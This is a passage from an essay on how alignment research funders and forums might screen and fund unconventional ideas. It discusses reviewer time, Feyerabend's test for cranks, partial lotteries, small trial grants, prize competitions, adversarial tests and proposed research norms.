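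Rereading everything is worthwhile if a valuable idea is worth more than about 600 hours of reviewers' time. An idea that helped prevent a catastrophe would be worth far more. But those reviewers could otherwise be doing research, and there may not be enough of them. Rereading only the doubtful cases finds half as many valuable ideas as rereading everything, in about a ninth of the time. The choice of second reader also matters a great deal, because someone with the same training as the first will tend to miss the same things.

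AI-assisted submissions make screening take longer. If the forum received 2,000 submissions and still only 5 were valuable, the first round would take about 255 hours per valuable idea. The moderators could then reasonably screen more strictly without being any more hostile to new ideas.

### What a reader can check

Feyerabend's distinction between a crank and a respectable thinker helps because a reader can apply much of it without mastering the framework. The reader can check whether the author has developed the idea, answered objections to it, and tried it on cases that seem to count against it.

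Williams has done some of this work. One comment starts from the Good Regulator Theorem, the theorem that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. Williams argues that because people keep forming new values as circumstances change, an AI needs a model of how they do this, and a fixed list of goals will not be enough. This is a definite argument about alignment that a critic could answer.

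Williams has handled objections less well. When a reader asked for the mathematics, Williams offered to email an algorithm and some case studies, so other readers of the thread could not check the algorithm.

Williams tested the closure model on the reception of Williams's own framework, where the model was most likely to seem right. Singular learning theory would be a harder test because it attracted funding and followers despite its unfamiliar mathematics. The model would be more convincing if it explained how that theory got past the filters.

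AI has made Feyerabend's questions easier to answer superficially. A language model can expand an idea, reply to objections and write a page of limitations within minutes. A discussion of limitations was a weak test even before that. In Navaie's pilot study, nine of the ten alignment papers discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent check. A reader learns more if a critic chooses the hard cases and the author says in advance what the framework predicts for each. This takes the author little effort, but it is difficult for someone whose framework is only a set of terms.

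### Lotteries, trial grants and hostile tests

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the unsuitable applications and the funder draws the winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which fund potentially transformative research. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when it cannot separate applications near the cut-off. The best argument for lotteries is that reviewers are bad at ranking good applications. In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers rated 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and those who rated the same application showed almost no agreement.

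When Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed Explorer Grant applicants in 2020, 63 per cent thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants and 25 per cent did not. But there is no good evidence yet that lotteries lead to better discoveries. They would also do little for a framework that nobody can follow, because reviewers would probably reject it before the draw. In the screening example, drawing ten grants from the 54 ideas that passed screening would fund, on average, less than one valuable idea. If each application is a lottery ticket, people with AI tools have a reason to submit many, so a funder would have to limit the number per person.

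Jamie Shaw has applied Feyerabend's views to research funding. *Feyerabend's Well-Ordered Science* (2021) starts from the difficulty of predicting which research will succeed, and combines Feyerabend's pluralism with the American philosopher Charles Peirce's economics of research. Peirce thought that scientists should often test an unlikely hypothesis first if the test is cheap. In a 2023 article on funding lotteries, Shaw points out that they vary widely and usually still rely on peer review. Evidence that reviewers are unreliable therefore supports some lotteries more than others, depending on what the reviewers decide.

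Peirce's advice favours small trial grants. There is better evidence for these, though it comes from a different field. In 2017 the economist Sabrina Howell compared companies that had narrowly won US Department of Energy grants for energy technology with companies that had narrowly missed them. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 to 19 per cent. Much larger second grants had little effect. Howell thinks the first grants helped because they paid for prototypes, which reduced investors' uncertainty. Alignment theorists may have no prototype to build, but many could use the money to write out an algorithm or run a first test.

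Trial grants of $20,000 for all 54 survivors in the example would cost about $1.1 million, a small fraction of what funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. Finding people who can judge the results would be harder than finding the money. A funder could make the results easier to judge by agreeing with each applicant beforehand on what would count as failure.

Prizes let people without contacts in the field compete. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make an AI report what it knows, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary Alice later worked on. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The judges looked for a counterexample to each proposal, a situation in which it would fail, so entrants did not have to run experiments. This is a good way to judge theories about systems that nobody has built yet. But the organisers chose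 the problem, so people who thought it was the wrong one could not submit work on a different problem.

Williams suggests open platforms where people would submit logical criticisms of safety assumptions, much as companies pay outsiders to find bugs in software. But a company can confirm a bug by reproducing it, while somebody has to judge whether a criticism is sound. Asking for counterexamples would make that judgment easier. Williams also wants to give proven contrarian thinkers the authority to intervene in research that rests on weak assumptions. Someone would first have to write and mark the test that identifies these people, and that person's blind spots would matter as much as anyone else's.

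Adversarial tests have worked in consciousness research, another field with strange theories. Supporters of two theories agreed in advance on what each one predicted, and independent laboratories tested the predictions on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both. One was integrated information theory, which more than a hundred researchers had called pseudoscience in a 2023 open letter. It still got a serious test because its supporters were willing to say what would count against it. Neither side gave up its theory, but other scientists learned where each theory has trouble.

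Navaie, who proposed eight principles for alignment research in July 2026, wants to make hostile tests routine. Authors would register their plans, release their data and code, publish negative results, and keep an updated record of what they do not know. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. They would also label conjecture as conjecture, which any outsider can do for free.

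A reviewer scores a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This shows that people can apply the principles consistently, but nobody has tested whether papers with high scores are more often right. The norms could also disadvantage unconventional work, because an author with no money may be unable to pay for a replication and a conceptual theory may have nothing to replicate. Navaie does plan for requirements that vary with the kind of claim. A researcher who adopts the norms alone also takes on extra work while competitors publish faster.

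Dedicated venues give a small school the protection that Chang recommends. The online journal *Distill* stopped publishing in 2021 when its volunteer editors were exhausted, but by then Anthropic was supporting mechanistic interpretability. The ILIAD conferences and the Alignment Journal may give theorists similar protection. Such venues work best for a group that already shares a vocabulary. A conference needs enough people who can follow one another's talks, so someone whose framework nobody else uses needs to find a collaborator first.

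Government calls for proposals can reach people outside AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million, and invited proposals from subjects such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Another British agency, ARIA, committed £59 million to a programme on safety by construction, an approach that companies had shown little sign of pursuing. Both programmes show that public money can support unconventional methods, but officials had to understand and choose the approach first. An applicant still has to connect the framework to a problem the funder has described.
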